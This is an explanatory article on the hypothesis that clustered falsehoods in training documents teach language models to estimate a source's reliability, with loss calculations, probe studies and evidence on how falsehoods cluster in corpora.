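# How clustered falsehoods in training documents may teach language models to track a source's reliability

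## The hypothesis and the puzzle it answers

A large language model learns to predict text by training on a vast collection of documents, which contain both true and false statements. Fiction, satire, conspiracy sites and careless writing presumably contain more of the false statements than reference works do. The hypothesis is that the model learns to estimate how reliable the current document is, even though nobody labels documents for reliability, and that this estimate affects the text it produces next.

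The hypothesis is meant to explain why a language model's internal state carries information about truth, even though training rewards the model for predicting the next words of a document whether or not they are true. *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of conflicting claims about COVID vaccines. The CDC, the US public health agency, writes that most studies suggest the vaccines are safe, while the conspiracy site InfoWars writes that contaminants in them can trigger cancer. The paper describes a "classic view" that a model will tend to repeat whichever statement is most frequent in its training data. But *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) showed that true and false answers can be separated using a model's internal state, without truth labels.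 *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) found that this internal information reflects more than how probable a statement is as text.

### Prediction, activations and probes

A model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) defines a language model as a conditional probability distribution p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) over the next token xᵢ, given the tokens before it. During training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The prediction loss is the average surprise, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave the actual next token. Surprise is measured in bits with base-2 logarithms and in nats with natural logarithms. A token with probability 1/2 has a surprise of one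 bit, and a token with probability 1/8 has a surprise of three bits. The loss does not depend on whether the text is true, so if the next word on a conspiracy page is "hoax", a model lowers its loss by predicting "hoax".

A latent variable is a quantity that helps to explain the data but does not appear in it. In an early case that Andreas recounts, Radford and colleagues (2017) trained a network on the text of 82 million Amazon product reviews without the star ratings. One unit came to track whether a review was favourable, and its value predicted the ratings of film reviews with 92 per cent accuracy. When the researchers held the unit at its highest or lowest value, the network wrote favourable or unfavourable reviews. A latent reliability variable would likewise be an estimate, inferred from the text, of how truthful the current document or speaker is.

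A network's activations are the numbers it computes internally as it processes each token. To find out what they encode, researchers often train a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activations and compares it with a threshold. If true and false statements separate along one direction in the space of activations, that direction is called a truth direction. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it. Researchers test whether it does by steering, which means adding a vector to the activations while the model runs and observing whether the output changes.

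*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes two stages in making an AI assistant. Pre-training teaches a model to predict documents, which produces a base model. Post-training then adjusts the base model on dialogues between a user and an assistant, so that the assistant's replies fit the developers' preferences, which produces a chat model. The reliability hypothesis is about what models learn in pre-training, so base models are the cleaner test of it, but the findings may carry over to chat models. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, 2025) found that the truthfulness direction was highly similar before and after post-training.

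### Four claims

The hypothesis breaks into four claims, and evidence for one does not establish the next.

1. Falsehoods cluster by document: one false statement makes others in the same document more likely. Counts in corpora where annotators have marked what is true and what is false bear on this claim. If errors fell at random across documents, a model would have nothing to track.
2. Tracking reliability lowers prediction loss. This is a matter for calculation. The saving depends on how strongly falsehoods cluster and how common they are, and it shrinks if the topic and wording of a document already give the model the same information.
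3. Models come to represent reliability. Training could miss a small saving. Experiments with small models and artificial documents show under what conditions a representation forms, and probes look for one in large models.
4. The representation changes what models write and what they learn. Researchers test the effect on writing by steering, by placing false statements in the prompt, and by checking whether a chat model shifts its answers to suit the apparent beliefs of a user. They test the effect on learning by training models on documents that carry source labels, and by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of texts. The two effects could come apart: a model might continue a dubious page in kind and still store the claims on it as facts.

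A model could also favour the truth without estimating reliability. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, and compared the probability of the correct solution with the total for every wrong solution that the error generator could have written. A model that merely reproduced frequencies would give the correct solution exactly 50 per cent of the combined probability. With random errors, a model of 86 million parameters gave it 59 per cent, while three smaller models showed no preference for it. With consistent errors, which all follow one learnable rule, the correct solution's share stayed slightly below half at every size, although it did gain share against one false rule that was constructed differently.

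Krestnikov first proposed that models prefer correct answers to random errors because no short rule summarises the errors. Two experiments designed to confirm this measured something else, so the mechanism is unknown. The 59 per cent figure still complicates the case for the reliability hypothesis, because a preference for correct answers can arise in a corpus that was not built around reliable and unreliable sources.

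### From imitated falsehoods to inferred sources

This line of research begins with *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a set of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief. The questions cover 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracies. *TruthfulQA* distinguishes two causes of false answers. One is a failure to learn the task, as when GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, gave 14812 as the product of 1241 and 123. The other is imitation, as when GPT-3 repeated the superstition that smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues call the mirror answer an imitative falsehood, meaning a false answer that is highly likely under the training distribution. Larger models fit that distribution more closely, so they should make fewer mistakes in multiplication and repeat more superstitions.

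The results matched this prediction. The largest models in each family were generally the least truthful, and the best model gave truthful answers to 58 per cent of the questions, compared with 94 per cent for a human participant. Larger models did better on control questions, which differed from the originals by one to three words and involved no misconception. Lin and colleagues tested models of the GPT-3 era, and they selected 437 of the questions by discarding candidates that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly. Joshi and colleagues note a later finding that truthfulness rises again beyond a certain model size.

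The effect of prompts matters more for the reliability hypothesis. With a standard introduction before each question, GPT-3 was truthful about 38 per cent of the time. An introduction that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" raised the figure to 58 per cent, and one full of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience lowered it to under 20 per cent. None of these introductions supplied facts relevant to the test questions. Andreas argues that a model which could only sample from a jumble of true and false answers would not respond like this, and that GPT-3 may distinguish the two and produce whichever suits the apparent author. The scoring weakens this argument, because TruthfulQA counts "No comment" as truthful. Lin and colleagues report that the prompts had no significant effect on the share of answers that were both true and informative. The professor introduction may have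 made the model more cautious without drawing out more of what it had learned.

Andreas argues more broadly that a language model predicting text sometimes infers partial representations of the writer's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these representations then affect what the model writes. To illustrate this with a toy experiment, Andreas imagined an encyclopedia with equal numbers of articles by three types of author. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article has a single author and no byline.

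Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and trained a small recurrent network to predict them. A linear probe on the activations at the fifth token identified the author's type with 98 per cent accuracy in new articles. When Andreas started the network from the average activations for A-type articles, it generated A-type propositions 89 per cent of the time. The training articles contradict one another, and so do the articles the network generates. Andreas concludes that one should not expect such a model as a whole to hold beliefs about propositions, and should attribute beliefs only to the authors it models in context.

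Neither the A set nor the B set is marked as true, so the experiment concerns who is writing and leaves open whether the writer is right. The persona hypothesis of Joshi and colleagues extends the idea to truthfulness. They define truthful text as text consistent with facts that most domain experts agree on, and untruthful text as plausible but incorrect information that the training data supports. They call each source of text an agent. No agent is right about everything, so a general notion of truth requires the model to connect agents that are truthful in different fields. They propose that such agents share a persona, a cluster of common features. In their notation, a persona λ generates agents θ ~ p(θ | λ), and each agent generates text x ~ p(x | θ). The BBC and the *New York Times*, for example, share a formal style and many beliefs. A model that places a new passage in the same cluster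 can then continue it truthfully, even on a subject it has never seen that source cover. The hypothesis also holds that the model can do this only if truthful agents share features.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) has since used the word "persona" more broadly, for all the latent characteristics, such as traits, values and style, that persist across one speaker's documents. Marks and colleagues argue that the assistant in a chat model is a persona learned in pre-training and refined in post-training, though they are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour this explains.

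In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) reduced the idea to a simpler one, the truth co-occurrence hypothesis. They assumed that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. If a passage calls the moon landing a hoax, a model that recognises the falsehood can raise the probability that the passage will later call the Earth flat. In their artificial documents, a hidden bit T determines whether two neighbouring statements are both correct or both random. Every document has the same form and vocabulary, so a model can infer T only by comparing the first statement with what it has memorised about the subject.

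Under the persona hypothesis, style can identify a source, so a formal tone could raise the model's estimate of reliability even on a subject the model has learned nothing about. Under the co-occurrence hypothesis, the model needs no stylistic cue, but it does need some facts to check the document against. Rewriting true and false documents in one style would therefore remove the stylistic cue but leave the factual one. The two hypotheses still overlap, because Joshi and colleagues count consistency with certain facts among the features that agents may share, and Ravfogel and colleagues present their hypothesis as a simple way to quantify the persona hypothesis.

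They also differ over what a model can do once it has identified an unreliable source. In the artificial documents of Ravfogel and colleagues, the false statements are random, so the best response is to spread probability more widely. A community with shared false beliefs, as in the moon-landing example, is more predictable, and a model can learn which falsehood is likely to follow.

### Claims, documents and confidence

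The truth of a claim, the reliability of the document containing it and the model's confidence are separate quantities. An unreliable document, such as a satirical article, may correctly state that Paris is the capital of France. A model that has memorised this fact may still give "Paris" a lower probability there, because the article has already made up other things. The model may be just as unsure of an obscure river's length in a careful reference work, because it never learned the figure.

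Most truth probes work on single, finished claims, and even there, what they detect may not be truth itself. Marks and Tegmark used simple, uncontroversial statements and acknowledge that these cannot separate what is true from what people widely believe. In the artificial documents of Ravfogel and colleagues, the "true" attribute is just the one that appears most often with a subject in training. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes on early layers seem to pick up surface features of the text.

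In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models track truth or plausibility. They prompted models with obvious truths and obvious falsehoods, each correctly labeled, and then asked about common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as the fact that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. During pre-training, the models switched back and forth between tracking what is true and what sounds true. A probe that scores well on easy statements might therefore be measuring either truth or plausibility.

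Evidence about documents has to come from elsewhere, such as activations recorded before the next claim appears or the effect of earlier text on later answers. Burns and colleagues reasoned in 2022 that a model that has just processed false text should predict more of it. To test this, they placed wrongly answered questions before a test question. Most of their six models were unaffected. In one model, the wrong answers made the output less accurate, but the truth signal for the test question in its activations stayed as accurate as before.

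A model can also represent confidence separately from truth. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes work by Miao and Ungar, who found that the direction predicting whether an answer is accurate is nearly perpendicular to the direction behind the confidence the model states in words. But confidence also responds to reliability. In the small model of Ravfogel and colleagues, a false first statement flattens the probabilities for the second. A low probability for the correct answer therefore does not show, on its own, whether the model treats the document as less reliable or never learned the fact.

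## Why tracking reliability improves prediction

The argument for tracking reliability rests on a calculation about the artificial documents of Ravfogel and colleagues. In these documents, a hidden bit T determines whether two neighbouring claims are both correct or both random. Each claim pairs a subject with an attribute, such as "the capital of France" with "Paris". Let g(x) be the correct attribute of subject x, and |A| the number of possible attributes. With probability ρ, T is 1 and both claims are correct. When T is 0, the generator picks each attribute independently from the |A| possibilities. The calculation compares two predictors of the second attribute that have both memorised every correct attribute. One ignores T, and the other has access to it.

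### The saving from one hidden bit

The predictor that ignores T does best by giving the correct attribute the probability α = ρ + (1 − ρ)/|A| and each wrong attribute the probability β = (1 − ρ)/|A|. Its average surprise is the entropy of that distribution:

L(without T) = −α log α − (|A| − 1) β log β

The predictor with access to T has no surprise when T is 1, because it gives the correct attribute a probability of 1. When T is 0, all attributes are equally likely and its surprise is log |A|. On average:

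L(with T) = (1 − ρ) log |A|

Subtracting the second loss from the first gives the saving:

Δ = −α log α − (1 − ρ)(1 − 1/|A|) log(1 − ρ) − ((1 − ρ)/|A|) log |A|

As |A| grows, α approaches ρ and the last term approaches zero, which leaves

Δ → −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ) = H₂(ρ)

H₂(ρ) is the binary entropy of ρ, the uncertainty about a coin that lands heads with probability ρ. Its two terms correspond to the two kinds of document. In a true document, the predictor without T gives the correct attribute a probability of about ρ, so its surprise is about −log ρ instead of zero. In a false document, both predictors have a surprise of at least log |A|, and the one without T has an extra −log(1 − ρ) because it assigns only 1 − ρ of its probability to random answers.

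Access to T reduces the average loss by 1 bit at ρ = 0.5, about 0.081 bits at ρ = 0.99 and about 0.011 bits at ρ = 0.999. At high ρ, most of the reduction comes from the few false documents. At ρ = 0.99, the loss falls by 6.6 bits on each false document and 0.014 bits on each true one, so the false 1 per cent of documents account for about four-fifths of the average reduction. Even a small reduction can be a large part of the loss on that token. With 512 attributes, the number Ravfogel and colleagues used in their main experiments, access to T lowers the loss at ρ = 0.99 from 0.17 bits to 0.09.

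A language model has no direct access to T, so it must infer it from the first claim. This is easy when there are many possible attributes, because a random pick is almost never correct. A wrong first attribute proves that T is 0, and a correct one makes it nearly certain that T is 1. With few attributes, a correct first attribute is weaker evidence that T is 1, because it could easily be a lucky guess. If there are only two attributes and ρ is 0.5, access to T would save 0.31 bits, but inferring it from the first claim saves only 0.07.

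### Sources that are partly reliable

Real sources are rarely all right or all random. Suppose that 90 per cent of sources are reliable and get 2 per cent of their claims wrong, while the other 10 per cent are unreliable and get 40 per cent wrong. Within each source, errors are independent. A reader who knows these rates and can recognise a false claim can use Bayes' rule to update the probability that the source is reliable. After one false claim it is

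(0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.40) = 0.018 / 0.058 ≈ 0.31

The forecast for the next claim is a weighted average of the two error rates. After one false claim, the chance that the next is also false is 0.31 × 0.02 + 0.69 × 0.40, or about 28 per cent.

| Claims read so far | Probability that the source is reliable | Chance that the next claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 5.8% |
| One true | 0.94 | 4.4% |
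| One false | 0.31 | 28% |
| Two false | 0.02 | 39% |

A false claim is 20 times as likely from an unreliable source as from a reliable one, but a true claim is only 1.6 times as likely from a reliable source as from an unreliable one. So it takes about six true claims to offset one false one.

In this example, checking one earlier claim reduces the average surprise about whether the next claim is false by about 0.024 bits. Knowing the type of source would reduce it by 0.095 bits. Checking more claims brings the reduction closer to that maximum.

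### When earlier claims help

The general condition does not depend on a hidden bit or on two types of source. The most that earlier claims can save on the next one is the mutual information between them:

I(earlier claims; next claim) = H(next claim) − H(next claim | earlier claims)

Here H is entropy, the average surprise of the best possible predictor. Ravfogel's result is the special case with very many attributes, where the first claim reveals T and the information it carries about the second claim equals the entropy of T.

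Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, apply the same reasoning to any sequence of tokens. At each position, a model's expected loss is at least the entropy of the next token given the tokens before it, and equals that entropy only if the model's probabilities match the true ones. If the statistics of the text do not change with position, this minimum loss never rises as the context grows. The amount by which it exceeds its long-run value, summed over every position in a context, equals the mutual information between that context and all the tokens that follow.

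The improvement disappears if errors are independent. Suppose every source in the example got 5.8 per cent of its claims wrong. The corpus would contain just as many falsehoods, but one false claim would not help to predict the next one, and the forecast chance of a false claim would stay at 5.8 per cent. Riechers and colleagues make the same point with a single biased coin, whose past tosses do not help to predict the next one. If each sequence instead comes from one of several coins with different biases, the early tosses help to identify the coin. The transformers they trained on such sequences came close to the predicted loss at each position.

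Sources that differ in reliability are like these coins, because a reliable source and an unreliable one can each make both true and false claims. Evidence about the source therefore builds up gradually and can mislead at first. When Riechers and colleagues trained a model on coins of many biases and then tested it on a fair coin, the loss rose over the first few tosses, because any result makes a biased coin look more likely. Similarly, a model's forecasts for a reliable source will temporarily get worse if the source happens to open with a mistake.

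How strongly falsehoods cluster in real documents has to be measured. The calculation also assumes that a document is equally reliable on every topic. If a writer is careful about football and careless about medicine, an error about a drug should change predictions about the writer's other medical claims much more than predictions about match results.

### Noticing an error requires knowing the fact

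A predictor needs g(x) to check the first claim and g(x′), the correct attribute of the second subject, to predict the second. Detecting that a document is reliable does not help a model predict a fact it never learned. If a model has learned a random half of the facts, it has learned both of the relevant ones in a quarter of documents, so the saving in the two-claim case falls to about a quarter. Longer documents make reliability easier to detect because they contain more claims the model can check, but the model must still have learned the correct attribute for the claim it is predicting.

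During pre-training, a model can check a claim only against what it has learned from other text. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024) examine a similar problem in human testimony in *Knowledge through social networks*, and distinguish two ways to estimate how reliable a source is. An outcome-based estimate compares reports with what later happened, as when researchers check pregnancy test results against births. A belief-based estimate relies on how plausible the reports already seem. For example, if someone tells you that the Earth is flat, you may find the idea very slightly more likely, but you will also trust that person less.

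The formulas that von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019) discuss in *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* make both changes at once. If P is the current belief in a claim and r is the expected reliability of the source, the belief after the source asserts the claim is

rP / (rP + (1 − r)(1 − P))

With their starting distribution for trust, r is about 0.67. A listener who thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the Earth is flat would raise that to 2 per cent and lower r to about 0.50.

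In Hahn and colleagues' simulations, agents who updated their trust in this way formed beliefs that were about as accurate as those of agents who assumed a fixed reliability of 0.66. The agents who updated their trust were also more likely to split into groups certain of opposite answers, because an agent with a mistaken belief will distrust accurate sources. But these agents considered only one claim and began undecided about it. In earlier simulations that von Sydow and colleagues describe, agents with some prior knowledge did somewhat better when they updated their trust. A language model that has learned thousands of uncontroversial facts has far more knowledge to check a source against.

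A model could still learn to track agreement with the majority instead of accuracy. If most of its training text repeats a misconception, a document that corrects the misconception will then look unreliable. Tracking agreement could lower the loss as long as documents that reject one popular misconception tend to reject others, because distinguishing the two groups of documents helps prediction regardless of which group is right.

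### Incentives and cheaper cues

Training may not find a solution with lower loss even when one exists. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024) reports that transformers trained on artificial sequences first learned a simpler solution, predicting from how often each token had appeared in the context, and that this delayed a better one. When the researchers changed the data so that these counts were no longer useful, the models learned the better solution faster, even as measured on the original data. Learning a rough guide to reliability might similarly delay learning a more accurate one.

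Explicitly estimating a hidden variable does not necessarily improve prediction. *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?* (2024) altered a transformer so that it had to summarise the context before predicting. The altered model inferred the correct latent variables on many tasks, but it predicted no better than the standard one because its prediction stage had not learned to use them well. A model could likewise estimate a source's reliability without lowering its loss. It could also achieve some of the reduction in loss without representing reliability as a single variable.

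Style may be the easiest cue to use. Suppose that 80 per cent of the unreliable sources in the earlier example use sensational headlines, compared with 5 per cent of the reliable ones. A sensational headline alone would lower the probability of reliability from 0.90 to 0.36, almost as far as one false claim does. Fact-checking can add only the mutual information that remains once the style is known, which would be zero if style identified the source perfectly.

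Some evidence suggests that models respond to style in this way. *Formality is Favored* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned Llama 2, an open model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, on contradictory biographies of invented people. When a newspaper-style biography conflicted with a novel-style one, the model later gave the newspaper's version the higher probability in 64 per cent of test statements, where 50 per cent would mean no preference. Because the people were invented, earlier training on facts about them cannot explain the preference. The experiment measured which claims a model learns, not how it predicts the next claim in a document.

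Models may also learn stylistic cues before they learn to check facts. In *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) found that transformers trained on natural language learn relationships among a few tokens before relationships among many. A misspelling can show up in a single word, but a model can detect a factual error only by combining the subject with the attribute. The finding is not directly about truth, but it suggests that a model could be using style long before it compares claims with facts. Comparing claims with facts would still help with misinformation written in sober prose.

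### Lower confidence or a specific falsehood

When falsehoods are random, as in Ravfogel's documents, a false first claim should lower the probability of the correct second attribute from about ρ to 1/|A|, the same as for every other attribute. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that random errors are a simplification, because real false claims are far from uniform.

Now suppose that all the unreliable documents follow one shared set of beliefs, in which each subject x has a specific wrong attribute f(x). A predictor that has learned both sets of attributes but ignores T will give g(x′) a probability of ρ and f(x′) a probability of 1 − ρ, so its average loss is H₂(ρ). If it uses T, its loss is zero, because T determines which of the two attributes appears. Tracking T therefore reduces the loss by H₂(ρ), however many attributes there are. This reduction is the same as in the random case with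 many attributes, but here the best prediction in an unreliable document is a specific false claim, f(x′).

To make the switch, a model has to learn the false beliefs as well as the true ones. Until then, shared falsehoods are as unpredictable to it as random errors, and lower confidence remains its best response. Joshi and colleagues created shared falsehoods in an arithmetic experiment by giving each operator one true and one false meaning. For example, an operator applied to 3 and 2 might give 5 under its true meaning, addition, and 1 when an untruthful agent reads it as subtraction. Probes recovered both answers from the trained model's activations much better than they recovered the answer to an unrelated operation, whether the equation came from a truthful or an untruthful agent. Joshi and colleagues suggest that the model computes both answers and then outputs the one that matches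 the agent.

The probability of the correct answer falls both when a model shifts towards a false system and when it becomes less confident in the correct answer, so that probability alone cannot distinguish them. Krestnikov met this problem in a further experiment on contradictory mathematics problems. When the errors were random, a model with 474 million parameters gave the correct solution 55 per cent of the combined probability. When one visible digit in the problem determined which wrong answer appeared, the share fell to 43 per cent. The model still favoured the correct solution over that wrong answer, giving it 65 per cent when only those two were compared. Krestnikov had kept only ratios of probabilities, so the results could not show whether the model had shifted towards the false system or lost confidence in the correct answer.

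## Do falsehoods cluster in real text?

The savings calculated above depend on false claims being concentrated in some documents. Ravfogel and colleagues appear to have made the only direct attempt to measure this. They used MAVEN-FACT, a dataset in which annotators labelled whether each event mentioned in a document happened. The labels do not record whether the documents are accurate, so the result may not support the hypothesis, although it appears to.

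### The MAVEN-FACT count

Ravfogel and colleagues kept only the events that annotators had labelled as certain to have happened or certain not to have happened ("certain-false"). This left 71,274 mentions in 2,913 documents, about 24 per document, and 2.09 per cent of the mentions were certain-false. If certain-false mentions were spread randomly across documents, two mentions from the same document would both be certain-false with probability 0.0209², or 0.00044. The observed probability was 0.0009, about twice as high. The share of certain-false mentions also varied more between documents than chance would predict, with a variance 1.23 times the binomial value.

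The paper also reports a chi-squared test, but gives the statistic as 4,170 in the main text and 4.174 in the appendix. The test also suits these data poorly, because it becomes unreliable when expected counts are low, and here they average only about 0.5 certain-false mentions per document.

A doubling sounds large, but certain-false mentions are so rare that the correlation between two mentions in a document is weak:

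(0.0009 − 0.00044) / (0.0209 × 0.9791) ≈ 0.02

After one certain-false mention, the chance that another mention is also certain-false rises from 2.1 per cent to 4.3 per cent. The mutual information between the two mentions is about 0.0003 bits, or 0.2 per cent of the uncertainty about a single mention. In the earlier example of reliable and unreliable sources, checking one claim reduced uncertainty by 0.024 bits, about 80 times as much. If the rate of certain-false mentions varies between documents according to a beta distribution, a common model for proportions, even knowing each document's exact rate would reduce uncertainty by only about 0.014 bits per mention.

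### What the labels measure

The larger problem is that "certain-false" means that, according to the text, the event did not happen. In *MAVEN-Fact*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2024) told annotators to judge each event from the text alone. One of their examples describes a driver who braked and reversed the engine but could not stop in time. The event "stop" is certain-false, although the sentence may be accurate. Under the guidelines, annotators look for words such as "prevent" and "cannot".

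By the same rule, an invented event that the author confidently reports as fact is labeled certain-true, so a page of fabrications could have no certain-false mentions. Under the guidelines, a claim that the document attributes to someone involved in the story is labeled "possible". Ravfogel and colleagues discarded those labels, which removed many of the disputed claims.

The count therefore measures how much events that did not happen cluster, which they could do for reasons unrelated to accuracy. For example, a single "not" can apply to several verbs. One annotation rule also creates some correlation, because if an event did not happen, annotators should give the same label to any event recorded as its precondition.

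Topic is another likely cause. Ravfogel and colleagues call the documents news articles, but Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *MAVEN*, took them from the introductions of English Wikipedia articles about major events. Military conflicts account for 32.5 per cent of the full collection, hurricanes for 10.7 per cent and concert tours for 5.7 per cent. An article about a failed siege or a cancelled tour will probably mention more things that did not happen than an article about a hurricane. Because every document comes from Wikipedia, the collection has little of the variation in reliability that the hypothesis is about.

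### Differences between websites

Comparisons between websites provide better evidence, although they concern whole articles and not individual claims. For *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*, Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026) collected 25,141 articles from 300 websites. Media Bias/Fact Check, which rates news outlets, had given 100 of the sites low credibility, 100 medium and 100 high. A language model, Llama 3.3, compared each article with Google search results and classed it as factual, mixed or misleading, without seeing the site's name. A simple classifier using only the number of articles in each class then placed sites on Media Bias/Fact Check's five-level factuality scale with 90 per cent accuracy. Giving more weight to recent articles raised this to 95 per cent.

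Those counts are useful only if misleading articles are more common on some sites than on others. The result is good evidence that they are, though it probably exaggerates the differences across the web as a whole, because a third of the sites came from the bottom of the credibility scale. Llama 3.3 may have been influenced by an article's tone as well as its facts, but its verdicts correlated strongly with those of human annotators, at 0.89.

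Many other datasets cannot be used to test for clustering because they were built on the assumption that it exists. *A Survey on Natural Language Processing for Fake News Detection* (2018) reports that the BS Detector tool judged articles only by the sites they linked to, so models trained on its labels learned the tool's rules. Lists of unreliable sites have the same limitation, and they also mix different kinds of falsehood. *CRED-1* (2026) merges two such lists into a set of 2,672 low-credibility domains that includes satire, fake news and conspiracy sites.

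Archives of fact-checks contain verdicts on individual claims, but fact-checkers choose claims that look doubtful and important. More than 75 per cent of the verdicts on the 251,326 claims described in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) were "false" or "misleading". The figure is therefore a poor measure of how common falsehoods are in ordinary text.

Misinformation on social media is even more concentrated. *Synthetic Politics* (2025) cites a finding that 0.1 per cent of Twitter users were responsible for nearly 80 per cent of the fake news shared during the 2016 US presidential election. *Unmasking Superspreaders* (2026) cites a report that attributed 65 per cent of COVID-19 misinformation to twelve people. But these figures describe who spreads misinformation, and one account can share the same story many times. Much of this material may also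 never reach a language model's training data, because Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages behind most training collections, omits pages that require a login (*Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, 2026).

### What pretraining corpora contain

*Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) classifies the pages in a 200-billion-token sample of Common Crawl by topic and format, and measures how two widely used quality filters change the mixture. FineWeb-Edu keeps pages that a model rates as educational, while DCLM-fasttext keeps pages that resemble a reference collection made up mostly of GPT-4 conversations. The table shows some of the formats most relevant to reliability, as percentages of the corpus.

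| Format | Before filtering | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM-fasttext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blogs | 22.9 | 16.2 | 26.0 |
| News articles | 9.0 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
| Comment sections | 8.3 | 4.4 | 12.4 |
| Encyclopedia-style articles | 3.6 | 15.2 | 6.9 |
| Academic writing | 2.7 | 9.7 | 4.9 |
| Spam and advertisements | 2.2 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Creative writing | 1.9 | 1.3 | 5.4 |

The formats are only a rough guide to accuracy. None of the 24 categories is for satire or misinformation, and a satirical article would presumably count as news or a blog post. But the table shows that the proportion of fiction or reference writing a model sees depends heavily on which filter the developer chooses. One filter quadruples the share of encyclopedia-style articles, and the other nearly triples the share of creative writing.

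The sample included about 18,500 websites with more than 1,000 documents each, and 14.7 million smaller ones. A model might learn the reputation of a large site from its many pages, but for most small sites it would have to rely on cues that apply across sources. The reliability hypothesis is that models do rely on such cues.

The balance between reliable and unreliable sites may also be shifting. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) examined the files that tell web crawlers which pages they may visit. Among sites with such a file, 60 per cent of reputable news sites barred at least one AI-related crawler, up from 23 per cent in September 2023, compared with 9.1 per cent of misinformation sites. Between 40 and 50 per cent of the reputable sites barred Common Crawl's crawler, compared with fewer than 5 per cent of misinformation sites. If crawlers respect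 these instructions, new collections will contain relatively more misinformation. As long as unreliable documents remain a minority, a model would then benefit more from recognising them.

### Four kinds of unreliable text

How much a model gains from recognising an unreliable document, and which cues it needs, depends on the kind of falsehood the document contains.

Fiction is usually easy to recognise from its dialogue and narration. Its falsehoods are consistent within a story but differ between stories. A detective keeps the same address from chapter to chapter, for example, but detectives in other stories live elsewhere. A model can learn the invented facts of a famous series because many pages repeat them, but it can't know those of an unfamiliar novel until the text states them. Fiction also contains many true statements. A novel set in Paris will probably put the Seine in the right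 place, so a model that became less confident about everything in the novel would predict its geography badly. It would do better to treat only the characters and events as unreliable and keep using what it has learned about the city.

Style can also be a misleading sign of reliability. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* lists Fandom, which hosts encyclopedias written by fans, among the most frequent domains in Common Crawl. Many Fandom pages describe fictional worlds in the sober prose of a reference work.

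Satire imitates the news. Its false claims are mostly one-off inventions about real people, offices and events, so a model can rarely predict the specific falsehood, although it can learn to expect something absurd. Chhetri, Das and Chowdhury (2025), in *WISE*, trained small language models to distinguish satire from misleading or manipulated content, using the titles of 20,000 Reddit posts. The best model was right 87.6 per cent of the time with titles averaging only 83 characters, so a short title can be enough to tell the two apart.

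Satire can be much harder to detect in single sentences, especially for a model without training on the task. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Detecting Satirical Code-Mixed Sentences* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna missed 10.1 per cent of satirical sentences but wrongly flagged 48.5 per cent of ordinary ones as satire. Fine-tuned open models wrongly flagged between 18 and 38 per cent. The sentences mixed languages, which made the task harder than usual. But a deadpan sentence may contain no sign of satire, and then a reader needs the headline or the rest of the article to recognise it.

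Misinformation is the kind of falsehood most likely to contain shared false beliefs. In *Diagnosing our datasets*, Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025) searched open pretraining corpora for documents about twelve disputed medical claims. They searched for two keywords close together, such as "vaccines" and "autism", then used GPT-4o to judge whether a sample of the matching documents supported each claim. They estimated that 46,000 documents in Dolma, a corpus of 2.3 trillion tokens, supported the claim that vaccines cause autism, or 31 per cent of the documents that took a side. The share was 61 per cent for the claim that fluoride causes cancer, but only 4 per cent for the claim that vaccines contain microchips.

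Documents supporting the disputed claims came mainly from commercial health sites, personal blogs and news articles, and rarely from research papers, clinicians' forums or medical encyclopedias. This is direct evidence from a real pretraining corpus that some false claims are concentrated in certain kinds of source. But Jia and colleagues counted each claim separately, so their figures do not show whether a page that blames vaccines for autism is also more likely to recommend ivermectin for COVID. Checking the same documents for several of the claims would be an easy first test of the co-occurrence hypothesis.

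Misinformation also contains many true details. For *MisSpans* (Liu, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), annotators compared 280 fake news stories with real versions and marked the exact words that were false. True and false details often appeared in the same sentence. Some false details distorted the original, such as by turning a company's loss into a profit, and others were new. Crowdworkers wrote most of the fake stories by rewriting real news in a similar style, so the amount of true material partly reflects their instructions. Even so, the stories show how little a fake may differ from an accurate report. Even with the real story for comparison, none of fifteen language models, including GPT-5, scored above 0.5 out of 1 at finding the false words.

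An article can mislead by omission without stating anything false, and a count of false claims would not capture what it left out. Lee and Lee (2024) found in *Measuring Falseness in News Articles based on Concealment and Overstatement* that false news left out more of the full story and overstated more of what remained.

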